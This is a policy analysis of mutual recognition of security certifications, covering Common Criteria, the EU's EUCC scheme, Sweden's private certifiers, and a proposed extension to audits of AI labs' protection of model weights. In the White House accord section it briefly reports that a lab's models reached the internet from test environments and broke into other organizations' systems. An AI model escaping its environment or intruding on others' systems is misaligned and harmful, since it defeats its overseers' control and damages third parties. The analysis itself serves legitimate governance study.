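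The subcommittee also had practical doubts about companies as certifiers. They might lack the competence to license and oversee laboratories, give in to people with money at stake, or fail to keep secrets. They might be unable to afford as much oversight as government certifiers perform, and it wasn't clear how they would take part in shadow certifications. These doubts don't explain why a country shouldn't have two government certifiers. One possible reason is that if one certifier rejected a laboratory's report, the laboratory could take its next product to a more lenient certifier.

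The rule covers only "purely" commercial certifiers, so it did not exclude the Netherlands, where the company TrustCB certifies under the oversight of a government body. The other members have recognized many Dutch certificates. The rule also remained in place after the arrangement's text changed in 2014.

### The European scheme

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) set up the EUCC, which has applied since 27 February 2025. It uses the same standard and methodology as the arrangement but sorts certificates into two levels by the depth of the vulnerability analysis. Components 1 and 2 count as "substantial" and components 3 to 5 as "high", so a plain EAL2 certificate is substantial and an EAL4 certificate is high.

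A certifier can be a public body or a company. According to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, a certifier needs only accreditation to issue certificates at the "substantial" assurance level, but also needs authorization to issue them at the "high" level. The country's national cybersecurity certification authority grants this authorization after interviewing the certifier's staff and reviewing at least one pilot certification.

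An earlier draft of the EUCC regulation would have taken EU countries out of the arrangement for the products the EUCC covers. Eurosmart (2023), an industry association, marked this passage as critical because it left no period in which certifiers could issue both kinds of certificate. The final regulation gave national certifiers until February 2026 to finish evaluations they had already started. The Dutch scheme, for example, stopped taking applications by 27 February 2025 but could issue certificates for another year (TrustCB, *EUCC and CCv3.1 FAQ*).

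Seven of the arrangement's 18 issuing members belong to the EU. Three of them, France, the Netherlands and Sweden, issued about 42% of all certificates from 2020 to 2024. Their laboratories also stood to lose customers. The evaluation company atsec reports in *One Year of EUCC* that it completed more than 91 evaluations under the Swedish scheme, and that 33 of the products were added to the American scheme's list of compliant products.

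### Oversight of every certificate

The members settled the matter in March 2025 with CCMC-011, "CCRA and EUCC Co-existence". It follows the Dutch model, in which a government body oversees a company that issues certificates. A private certifier can issue a European certificate without the arrangement's involvement. To add the arrangement's mark, it needs a license from a government body that is an authorizing member, and that body must also approve each certificate. CSEC's *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) describes how Sweden does this.

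To get a license, a company submits its accreditation, its quality and security manuals, and the documents from a pilot certification, including the laboratory's technical report. CSEC assesses the company's working methods and technical competence, much as a certifier does before it licenses a laboratory.

CSEC then checks each product twice, unless the company leaves the whole check to the end. When the company applies, CSEC reads the draft security target and the evaluation plan and states whether the certification may go ahead under the arrangement. At the end, CSEC receives the technical reports, the certification report and the draft certificate, with confirmation that the company has closed every open point. If CSEC is satisfied, it approves the mark and publishes the certificate on the Common Criteria portal. The company can also apply after issuing the European certificate and then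 reissue it with the mark.

If CSEC finds a problem with a Swedish certifier's work, it withholds the mark, but the European certificate stays valid. A ministry in Stockholm could therefore treat a firewall as certified while one in Tokyo does not. This would be harmless if the certifier had only missed a formality specific to the arrangement, but hard to defend if CSEC thought the certifier had accepted a poor vulnerability analysis.

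European law has a separate remedy for when a certifier fails in its obligations. The national authority must identify the affected certificates and analyze the consequences, and the certifier must then decide whether to keep or withdraw each one. In Sweden the authority is the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration (FMV), which CSEC is part of, so it should learn of the problem quickly.

The new procedure answers most of the doubts from 2006:

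| Doubt in 2006 | Safeguard in the Swedish procedure |
|---|---|
| Companies may lack the competence to oversee laboratories | CSEC licenses both certifiers and laboratories, after reviewing a pilot certification |
| People with a commercial interest may influence them | Accreditation, documented rules on impartiality, and CSEC's review of each certificate |
| They may be unable to afford enough oversight | They must show that they have enough qualified staff |
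| They may not keep secrets | Documented security procedures and staff training |
| They may not take part in assessments | They must supply candidate certifications and attend meetings with the assessors |
| Governments would no longer be trusting one another | A government body remains the member and approves the mark |

The safeguard on cost is probably the weakest, because a company with enough staff when it gets its license may cut staff when business is slow.

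Foreign assessors are now further from the product. A Japanese expert visiting Sweden used to judge the questions CSEC had put to a laboratory, but now has to judge how well CSEC checked the private certifier that checked the laboratory. But CSEC is much more likely than foreign experts to notice a private certifier's poor work, because it sees the technical report for every certificate that gets the mark, while they may read two files in five years.

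Although peer assessments now cover both the government body and the companies it licenses, the members don't seem to have updated their procedures. The newest published CCRA procedure for shadow certification is the 2020 edition. In October 2025, CSEC still expected an update, and a comparison of the arrangement's requirements with ISO/IEC 17065 was in progress. Until the procedures change, a team assessing Sweden would have to agree with its hosts on how many companies to visit.

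### Sweden's private certifiers

Sweden has chosen to have only private certifiers under the EUCC. In February 2025, atsec announced that it was the first organization accredited for the European scheme. It had prepared by certifying products under its own private Common Criteria scheme, as Mozuraite Araby reported in *Exciting Milestone*. Its certifier is now authorized for vulnerability analysis up to component 4, which atsec equates with EAL5, and by early 2026 it had several certifications in progress. A second company, Combitech (2026), offers certification up to component 3 and tells customers that the arrangement's members may recognize its certificates up to EAL2 once CSEC has overseen them.

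Both companies also evaluate products. Combitech's certifier and laboratory belong to the same organization, though Combitech's rules require strict independence between them and the certifier assesses the laboratory at least once a year. atsec's certifier has approved atsec's own laboratories in Sweden and Germany. During the transition, CSEC, the government certifier, let developers move unfinished certifications to a private certifier associated with the laboratory evaluating the product.

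This is close to what the members feared in 2006. A certifier who sends back a colleague's report delays a paying customer and costs the company money. Accreditation requires safeguards, but if a certifier asks fewer questions, the file may still look normal. CSEC has some chance of noticing because it reads the laboratory's report itself and can ask questions the company didn't.

CSEC may find it harder to maintain its own competence. According to Swedac's *Försvarets Materielverk*, FMV is still accredited to certify products under Common Criteria, and the latest decision is from August 2026. This keeps its formal standing, but its staff will mostly review other people's certifications. If more countries do as Sweden did, fewer government employees will have enough experience as certifiers to serve as assessors. The members would then have to borrow assessors from companies or rely more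 on countries outside Europe.

Germany has kept its state certifier, BSI. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-0007* (2026) certifies TactiGuard PG, a product of Saab's Danish subsidiary, at the high level with an EAL4 package. The arrangement recognizes the certificate up to EAL2. Because BSI is a government body, Germany doesn't need a second body to check certificates like this one. In Spain, a private certifier has issued a certificate at the substantial level, according to ENISA's *Nyheter*. The EUCC permits private certifiers but doesn't require any country to use them.

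### How the EU assesses its own certifiers

The EUCC has its own peer assessment, under Articles 45 to 47 of the European Commission's regulation. It applies only to certifiers that issue high-level certificates. The European Cybersecurity Certification Group, where the EU countries' authorities meet, draws up the schedule.

| | Periodic assessment under the arrangement | EUCC peer assessment |
|---|---|---|
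| Who undergoes it | Certifiers of all authorizing members | Certifiers that issue high-level certificates |
| Who assesses | At least two experts from other members | At least two experts from certifiers in different EU countries |
| Interval | About five years | At most five years |
| Products | At least two | At least two, plus a protection profile if the certifier has certified one at the high level |
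| Laboratories | Not assessed | Assessed for smart cards and certain other hardware |
| Right to refuse | Yes | No |
| Publication | None | Report and opinion, without sensitive details |

The European experts need two years' experience in certification, as experts do under the arrangement. To assess certification of smart cards or similar devices, they must also have worked in that field and helped authorize a laboratory. During such an assessment, they visit the laboratory and question its evaluators about methods of attack. An arrangement team can finish its work without meeting an evaluator, so the European team should learn more about whether the laboratory's results can be trusted. But in both systems the certifier proposes the products for review, and the team reviews only two, which is a small sample.

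Because certifiers can be companies, an expert may be assessing a competitor. The certifier can object to the choice of experts if it has good reason. The national authority that supervises the certifier attends as an observer, together with at least one other country's authority.

The experts grade each fault by how serious it is. The certifier comments on their draft and commits to corrections, and the experts state whether these would be enough. The group of authorities can set a deadline. The group may issue a positive opinion if the certifier has no faults or corrects them, and a negative one if the certifier misses the deadline. ENISA publishes the opinion and the report on its website, so a developer could learn the result before choosing a certifier, which developers can't do under the arrangement.

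A certifier keeps its authorization after a negative opinion unless the national authority withdraws it, which the authority must do if the certifier no longer meets the conditions. An authority might be reluctant to close its country's only high-level certifier, but it would have to explain its inaction after the report appeared.

The amendments of December 2024 and December 2025 did not change these rules, but the later one, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), requires ENISA to publish each product's security target, in English as well as the original language. This will help outsiders see what certifiers accepted. The peer assessments have no track record yet, since certifiers that began issuing high-level certificates in 2025 may not be due for assessment until 2030.

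The EU also reviews the national authorities that supervise certifiers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2540* (2025), two other authorities and the Commission examine each authority every five years, visit for at most three days and publish a summary. They check, among other things, whether the authority keeps certification separate from supervision and has the power to inspect certifiers. Sweden's and Germany's reviews are due by the end of 2026.

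National reviewers don't need experience as certifiers. Belgium, Cyprus and Estonia supplied the reviewers for a pilot, according to ENISA's *The concept of Peer Reviews*, and none of the three issues certificates under the arrangement. Small countries can do this work because a peer review examines an authority's powers and procedures. It wouldn't show whether a certifier had understood a laboratory's analysis of a firewall.

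### Whether accreditation is enough

In *Svar på remiss av Europeiska kommissionens cybersäkerhetspaket* (May 2026), its response to a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, FMV argues for relying on accreditation. It wants to accept the judgment of Swedac, the Swedish accreditor, on whether a certifier is competent, and to check only that everyone has followed the proper process, even at the high assurance level. It argues that anything more would duplicate work and fit poorly with its role as a supervisor. A law that made authorities re-examine certifications would in effect force Sweden to set up the state certifier it had chosen not to have.

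The European rules partly support this position. When accreditors apply ISO/IEC 17065, they must also take account of a document on accrediting certifiers for the EUCC, which the EU adopted in December 2024 and which appears in ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*. If such documents described the necessary technical competence well enough, and accreditors brought in people able to test it, peer assessment might add little.

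An accreditor can confirm that a certifier hired qualified reviewers, gave them procedures and recorded their decisions. If a laboratory cut its vulnerability analysis short, the accreditor can check that somebody signed off on the change. Judging whether the shorter analysis was enough requires someone who has reviewed similar evaluations. Such people are hard to find because most of them work for certifiers and laboratories. A foreign certifier's staff have this experience, and they have a reason to ask whether the analysis was enough because their own government will have to accept the certificates.

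FMV would abolish the extra authorization except where it is absolutely necessary, and it gives mutual recognition as an example of such a case. It apparently accepts that foreign governments will want more than accreditation by Swedac.

EU law requires peer assessment only for certificates at the high assurance level. A country outside the EU can have its certificates recognized under the EUCC only through an agreement with the EU, and that agreement must include a joint mechanism equivalent to peer assessment if it covers the high level.

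The arrangement is stricter at the lower level. When a Swedish company sells an EAL2 firewall, European buyers rely on accreditation, while Japanese buyers also have CSEC's review of the certificate and a peer assessment of CSEC.

The difference is partly explained by what each side can do about a bad certificate. EU authorities must check a sample of at least 4% of certificates each year, and they can investigate companies. The original certifier may carry out the new review, which makes the check less independent. Still, a Swedish authority can demand answers from a Swedish certifier, which a Japanese ministry can't do. Peer assessment partly makes up for the powers that governments don't have in one another's countries.

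FMV's response also contains an argument against its own position. FMV opposes new EU fees for certifiers, citing official inquiries that warned of companies favoring profitable work over work that matters to society, which could harm quality and independence. If a fee could have that effect, ordinary commercial pressure presumably could too, and an accreditor would have to detect it.

CSEC's decisions could provide better evidence. Every company that applies for the mark is already accredited, so each refusal on technical grounds would reveal a mistake that accreditation had failed to prevent. CSEC has to record its reasons, and it could publish the number of refusals without naming a product. Several years without a refusal would support FMV's view, provided CSEC was still reading the reports closely.

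## What an AI lab security audit certifies

CSEC can refuse its mark to a badly reviewed firewall because there is a standard for firewalls, and CSEC can read the laboratory's report and withhold the certificate. To recognize another country's audit of an AI lab, a government would also need a standard, a report and a certificate, and most of these are missing as of late 2026.

Foreign governments have good reason to care how well a lab protects its models. Most frontier AI companies keep their model weights secret and add safeguards to the public versions, such as filters that block help with weapons. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without those safeguards, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). A theft from a data center in Texas could therefore harm people in Finland, whose government has no say in the data center's security.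 According to the same paper, thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

### Five levels of security

Most attempts to grade a lab's security go back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute. They defined five security levels by the attackers a lab could probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives short definitions:

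| Level | What the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most of those powers' top-priority operations |

Unlike Common Criteria assurance levels, RAND's levels describe how strong the defenses are, not how thoroughly anyone has checked them. A lab could claim SL3 whether it had undergone a year of outside scrutiny or none at all.

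As a result, people disagree about where the labs stand. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met SL3. About a year later, the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. The companies may have improved, or the newsletter's assessment may have been more generous. The same article describes an incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorized group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access meant for a contractor. Using a model is different from copying its weights, but an auditor would still want to know how outsiders were able to use the contractor's access.

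Some of the labs' promises are too vague to audit as written. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer who, citing RAND, promised to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. The reviewers gave this pledge no credit for measurable thresholds. An auditor would have to decide what "extremely difficult" meant before checking whether the company had achieved it.

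Existing standards fill part of the gap. According to *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 (a US government standard for protecting sensitive information) or an equivalent. SL4 includes the stricter standards for high-impact systems. Auditors outside AI already know how to check these standards.

### What an auditor would examine

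*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard from March 2026, written for a nonprofit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, much as vendors help write collaborative protection profiles. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, but these give a fair idea of what an audit would involve. The checks in the right-hand column below are suggestions and do not come from the draft.

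| Area | Requirement in the draft | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Two people authorize critical operations, and only tested, signed software runs where the weights are | Read the access logs and try to run unsigned software |
| Staff | Five sensitivity levels, with deeper vetting and closer monitoring at the higher ones | Sample the vetting files and interview staff |
| Networks | No connection to outside networks, and a physical limit on data leaving the systems that hold the weights | Trace the connections and measure the limit |
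| Data centers | Walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, interlocking doors, and shielding against radio leaks | Inspect the building and time the response to an alarm |
| Chips | Protection for the model even if an attacker controls the host computer | Review the manufacturer's design and test samples |
| Suppliers and outside data | Checks for counterfeit parts, and isolation of all incoming data until the lab has screened it | Read inspection records and submit harmful test data |

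The limit on outgoing data is probably the easiest to test. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. At one megabit per second, copying them would take 93 days, and the lab would have a much better chance of noticing. An auditor can measure the limit with a trial transfer, and a second auditor could reproduce the result.

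It is much harder to establish whether the lab as a whole could resist an attack by a state. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. No auditor can stage such an attack, so a verdict of SL5 would rest largely on an argument that the defenses ought to hold. Evaluators missed the EUCLEAK flaw for years, although they had far less to search in a chip than an auditor would in a company.

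Labs can't meet some of the requirements on their own. The memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the host computer's processor, and chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. Screening incoming data for hidden attacks is an unsolved research problem, so an auditor could confirm that a lab screens its data but not that the screening would stop a skilled attacker. The task force also doubts that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents.

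Governments could help with vetting, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. That might improve security, but a government that had helped build a lab's defenses would find it hard to judge them impartially.

The draft makes the lab's chief security officer or site security manager responsible for accrediting the secure buildings, under rules adapted from those that the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes for rooms holding secret intelligence. Foreign experts could interview that person, but they would be assessing the lab itself rather than an independent certifier.

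### A company instead of a product

The Dutch certificate for FortiOS 7.0.7 covers only that version. An AI lab has no single version to certify, because at any moment it may have several models in training, others that only its staff use, and special versions for particular customers.

| | Product certificate | Lab security audit |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One version in a stated configuration | A company's models, computers, staff and decisions |
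| How long the result holds | Normally a five-year listing | From days to about a year, depending on the finding |
| Where the evidence is | Partly in a product that the laboratory can test on its own premises | Mostly inside the company |
| What a leak could reveal | Trade secrets and flaws in a product | How to steal a model |
| How many there are | Nearly 2,000 certificates in five years | Perhaps a few dozen companies |

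Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors can correctly assess what they examine and still misjudge the company. A lab might protect its public service with strong passwords and careful monitoring while leaving its training computers exposed. An auditor who tested only the service would report good security, even though a thief could still break into the training computers. They therefore want auditors to look at the whole organization, including who makes decisions and where all the computing hardware is.

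Parts of such a broad finding go out of date at different times. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking slow-moving matters, such as governance and general security, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the settings that change most often. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade when an important assumption behind it stopped being true. Nobody has yet agreed on how large a change has to be to require another review. A lab that moved its weights to a new data center would clearly need one, but a lab that gave 20 more engineers access to the weights might argue that it didn't.

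The evidence from a lab audit is also more dangerous to disclose than the evidence from a firewall evaluation. Knowing that a lab's guards take 20 minutes to answer an alarm, for example, would help a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Auditors might therefore have to work on the premises, use computers the lab monitors, and publish only a summary. Under the SL5 draft, anyone without the highest internal clearance needs a constant escort in the secure areas, and this would presumably include auditors. Export controls may also keep foreign nationals from seeing some of the material.

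Labs are few and concentrated in a handful of countries. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025. Most were American, but the list included Naver from South Korea, Cohere from Canada and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. China also has leading labs, but several of them publish their weights, which leaves much less to steal once a model is released.

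Auditors will find it hard to stay independent with so few customers. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. A firm that audited six labs, charged them equally and had no other business would get almost 17% of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold. They would prefer that labs stop paying their auditors directly, but they leave open who should pay instead.

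### How far to trust an audit

A security level doesn't indicate how it was established, so an audit needs a second grade that does. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are roughly equivalent to EALs for products. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates for the two highest levels depend on significant investments being made soon.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | Main basis for the findings | Expected to be feasible |
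|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Tests of one system and the company's own statements | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Direct evidence from several systems, documents and interviews | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Years | Several million dollars a year | Access to everything, with continuous monitoring | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks of the hardware | Possibly late 2027 |

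A useful certificate would have to give both grades. "SL4 at AAL-1" would mean that the auditor had mostly taken the lab's word that it could stop a state's ordinary operations. At AAL-2, auditors should catch basic security failures, but they still assume that the company isn't deceiving them. At AAL-3, they directly verify everything important in the company's security. A foreign ministry of defense would probably want at least AAL-3, but nobody can yet provide an audit at AAL-3 or above.

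AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must account for someone determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to arms control and suggest that it might one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with safety and security standards. Auditors from more than one country might then have to take part.

Practice has barely reached the first level. One of the earliest examples Brundage and colleagues give is a review by METR, an evaluation organization, of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. That review covers how a model might behave, which is a separate issue from whether someone could break in and steal it. OpenAI has likewise supported outside testing of its models before release since GPT-4. There seems to be no published third-party audit of how well a lab protects its weights. Labs may have commissioned confidential ones,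 since companies often pay outsiders to try to break into their systems. Many technology companies also hold general certificates for managing information security, but these don't establish whether a company could resist an attack by a state.

The public knows about AI labs' security mostly from the labs' own accounts. In a report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic describes limits on outgoing data, control over the software on employees' computers, and a rule that two people must authorize certain actions. It designed these against non-state attackers, so even a perfect audit of them would not show whether they could stop a state. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits. If Anthropic publishes the results, they could become the first real example of what another country might recognize.

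### Laws that cover security without a certifier

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all deal with lab security. Brundage and colleagues compared them with company policies on four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Information security was the only one that all of them covered fully.

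Auditors can check a lab against these texts, but the texts don't establish anyone to certify that a lab has dealt with the risks they cover. Brundage and colleagues discussed them and still recommended setting up a program to accredit auditors, which suggests that none of the texts had supplied one. Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. This body could inspect audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation, and a government would approve its standards.

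This body would most resemble a Common Criteria certifier, because it would oversee the auditors. Foreign experts could ask it why it had accepted a thin report, much as they ask CSEC. But it would set standards and check auditors in general, whereas a certifier reviews every evaluation before issuing a certificate. With only a few labs to cover, the body could perhaps review every audit too.

### The White House accord

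The audits closest to happening come from a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent board members oversees all of this.

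According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in December that each would set up the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. They will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold the first board review by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and those standards will be the companies' own. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

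These audits won't necessarily check how well a lab protects its model weights. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety". The controls Mascellino describes concern what models can do and whether they break into other systems, and he mentions none against theft. Safety and security checks do overlap somewhat. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems. An auditor who checks whether a model can get out of a closed network has to examine some of the barriers that should also keep a thief from taking the weights out.

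The accord has no equivalent of a certifier. Each company picks its own auditor, which takes the place of a Common Criteria laboratory, and no public body has to license that auditor or review its report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Trump called the accord morally binding. An order he signed earlier in the year concerns government review of models, not the labs' security. Fortune (2026) described that order as a voluntary collaboration with AI companies.

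The government has a task force that follows the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its other leader. Several Common Criteria certifiers belong to intelligence or defense agencies, so Clayton's position wouldn't rule out a similar role for the task force. The task force would first need the power to reject an auditor's work, and neither Stan nor Mascellino mentions such a power.

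In November 2026, the British Prime Minister's Office announced that it would use the country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international compact on AI that includes independent checks. The other governments have yet to negotiate it, so they could still leave the checks to auditors the companies choose, give them to national bodies, or create a new body.

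## The case for applying the arrangement to AI lab audits, premise by premise

If governments assigned AI lab audits to national bodies, each government would still have to decide whether to believe the other countries' results. Peer assessment addresses the same problem for firewall certifications.

Nobody seems to have publicly proposed using the arrangement for AI lab security audits, or argued against it. The closest proposals involve other forms of mutual recognition. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) calls for mutual recognition agreements and "common criteria for AI safety and risk assessments", but by this it means shared rules for selling AI models across borders, not ISO/IEC 15408. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) would extend IAF and ILAC, two international networks in which national accreditation bodies accept one another's work, to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance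 2026* (2026) already counts membership in these networks as one sign that a country can cooperate on AI across borders, though a country can be a member even if its accreditor has only worked with laboratories in unrelated fields, such as water or concrete testing.

### The argument

The argument below is therefore a reconstruction, based on how the arrangement works. It has five premises:

1. The states share a security standard precise enough for two certifiers to reach the same verdict on the same lab.
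2. Each state with labs has a competent certifier that is independent of them.
3. Foreign experts can judge the certifier from its records without learning the labs' secrets.
4. No state gains more than it loses by passing a weak lab, or by using assessments to spy.
5. A certifier that fails its assessment loses recognition.

If all five premises hold, a state may rely on another state's audit without inspecting the lab. As with certified firewalls, it would be accepting only that competent people examined the lab to a stated depth.

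### Three states and three labs

Suppose state A has two AI labs, B has one and C has none. A and B each have a certifier, which licenses auditors, reviews every audit and issues certificates. C only recognizes their certificates. Each lab has one full audit a year, the slower of the two rates that Brundage and colleagues suggest for matters such as governance. Over five years, A's certifier reviews ten audits and B's reviews five.

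C employs nobody with experience as a certifier, so under the arrangement's rules, experts from A and B would assess each other's certifiers. The two files required for a periodic assessment of A's certifier could cover every lab in the country. They would be much longer than the file for a firewall, but the experts would no longer have to guess about labs they hadn't read about.

The drawback is that visitors can't read about the certifier without reading about the labs. A certifier with hundreds of files can show visitors harmless ones. A's certifier has only two labs, and blacking out their names would achieve little, because a visitor from B's certifier would recognize either company from the size of its data centers. B's certifier has only one lab, so any question about how the certifier handled an audit is also a question about how that company guards its weights.

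Five years between assessments is also a long time in AI. A certifier assessed in mid-2021 and mid-2026 would have had its first assessment before ChatGPT existed and three years before RAND published its security levels. If a lab releases a major model every six months, it releases ten between assessments. Many of these don't change the certifier's work, since doors and staff vetting stay much the same. But a more capable model is more attractive to steal, and thieves can use better models too. Foreign experts might approve a certifier when the labs it certifies need to stop criminals, and two years later it might be judging defenses against states.

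C has no staff who could check any of this, so it has to trust B about A, and A about B.

### Whether two certifiers would reach the same verdict

Some security requirements, such as the draft SL5 standard's limit on outgoing data, leave little room for disagreement. The collaborative protection profiles show that vendors and governments can turn vague claims into lists of tests. Even rivals might agree on part of a standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers process and management standards, such as incident response plans, suitable for a group that includes both the United States and China, but suggests leaving safety thresholds to like-minded states.

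Foreign governments would most like a verdict on the whole lab, which is much harder to standardize. At the higher levels, the verdict would rest on judgment, because no auditor can reproduce an attack by a state. Country A's certifier might rate a lab SL4 while country B's rates it SL3 from the same file, without either breaking a rule. The standards that everyone can accept also tend to establish the least about a lab's security, since a lab with an excellent incident plan can still have its weights stolen.

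The Common Criteria members had a similar difficulty with deep evaluations, and in 2014 they narrowed the range of evaluations they recognize. States could likewise recognize one another's findings on measured requirements and let each government judge the overall level itself.

A and B could also test how far their certifiers agree. Together they could write an audit file for a fictitious lab, so that no real company had to reveal anything, and plant a dozen faults in it. Staff in each country who hadn't seen the answers would then review the file. If both certifiers found the same ten faults, the first premise would look reasonable for faults of that kind. The exercise wouldn't cover faults that auditors fail to notice in the lab and so never write down.

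### Whether the certifiers are competent and independent

A government can build a competent certifier if it wants one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketches three for AI developers. In the most demanding one, a new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect developers in person, and the government would run its own penetration tests (attempts to break in). Penalties could go as far as suspending a developer's operations, whereas CSEC has no comparable authority over a firewall maker.

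Britain has shown that a government can also recruit people who understand frontier models. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, the UK AI Security Institute was the only non-American body with access to judge the safety of Claude Mythos, and it published an evaluation within a week. But the institute was testing the model's capabilities, and people who are good at that may know little about staff vetting or the physical security of a data center.

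Independence is likely to be the bigger problem. A firewall certifier seldom has much reason to care whether a particular firewall passes, but a government may want its lab to succeed for military, economic and diplomatic reasons, and may come to own part of the lab. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that President Trump and other American officials have favored taking stakes in AI companies, after the government's deal for 10% of the chip maker Intel. In B, where a single lab employs most of the country's experts, the certifier would probably recruit from that lab and lose people to it. It would also get practice from only one full audit a year. Another of Mitch and colleagues' options is for an industry consortium to certify AI companies, which would barely satisfy the premise.

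B could put its certifier in a different ministry from the one that holds any shares in the lab, and bar the certifier's staff from going straight to work there. Or A and B could share a certifier, which would then handle three audits a year. But with only three states, no other certifier would be left to assess it.

### What the files give away

An assessor doesn't need the model weights, or even most of the lab's technical details, to judge a certifier. If the auditors skipped a test, the assessor needs to know whether the certifier noticed and how it responded. The arrangement's precautions, such as nondisclosure agreements, redacted copies and a reading room on the certifier's premises, would be useful here.

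Nuclear inspectors have dealt with more dangerous secrets. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency began to use intelligence from national governments after the discovery of secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency showed this material to only a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished leaks. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whose research the paper cites, concluded that states shared more intelligence as a result.

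The part of a file that an assessor most needs may also be the part most useful to a thief. Suppose auditors managed to run an unsigned program on a computer that held model weights, and the lab changed a setting in response. To judge whether the certifier was right to accept the change, the assessor has to know how the auditors ran the program. If the certifier redacts the method, the assessor can confirm only that someone signed off on the change.

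Even close partners are wary of sharing sensitive information. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the EU AI Office and the UK AISI align their methods and recognize each other's measurements of risk. But it would have them separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies.

The United States went further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to RUSI, the order made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order covered use of the models rather than visits to the lab, but a government that won't let an ally's citizens use a model seems unlikely to let them read how its developer protects it.

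A description of a security hole does less harm once the lab has closed it, so assessors could read files that are six months or a year old. This delay wouldn't help with things the lab can't easily change, such as the layout of a building.

### What a state could gain by cheating

A state has a strong interest in its own labs' security. If someone steals a model from one of them, the state loses a commercial and perhaps a military advantage. By comparison, the Netherlands suffers very little when a firewall with a Dutch certificate fails in Tokyo. On this point, the fourth premise looks stronger for AI labs than for most products the arrangement covers.

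But A can be thorough without being candid. Its certifier could examine a lab strictly, have it fix what it can in private, and then issue a more generous certificate than the lab deserves. A would know the truth and lose nothing in security, while its customers and foreign governments would worry less. Honesty pays for A only if

p × L > g

where *g* is what A gains from the generous certificate, *p* is the chance that foreign assessors notice, and *L* is what A loses if they do. If the gain is worth 10 and the assessors notice one time in five, the loss has to exceed 50. For a firewall, the gain may be little more than a customer's goodwill. For a lab that is racing B's lab, it could be months of progress, because fixing a weakness might mean slowing down research.

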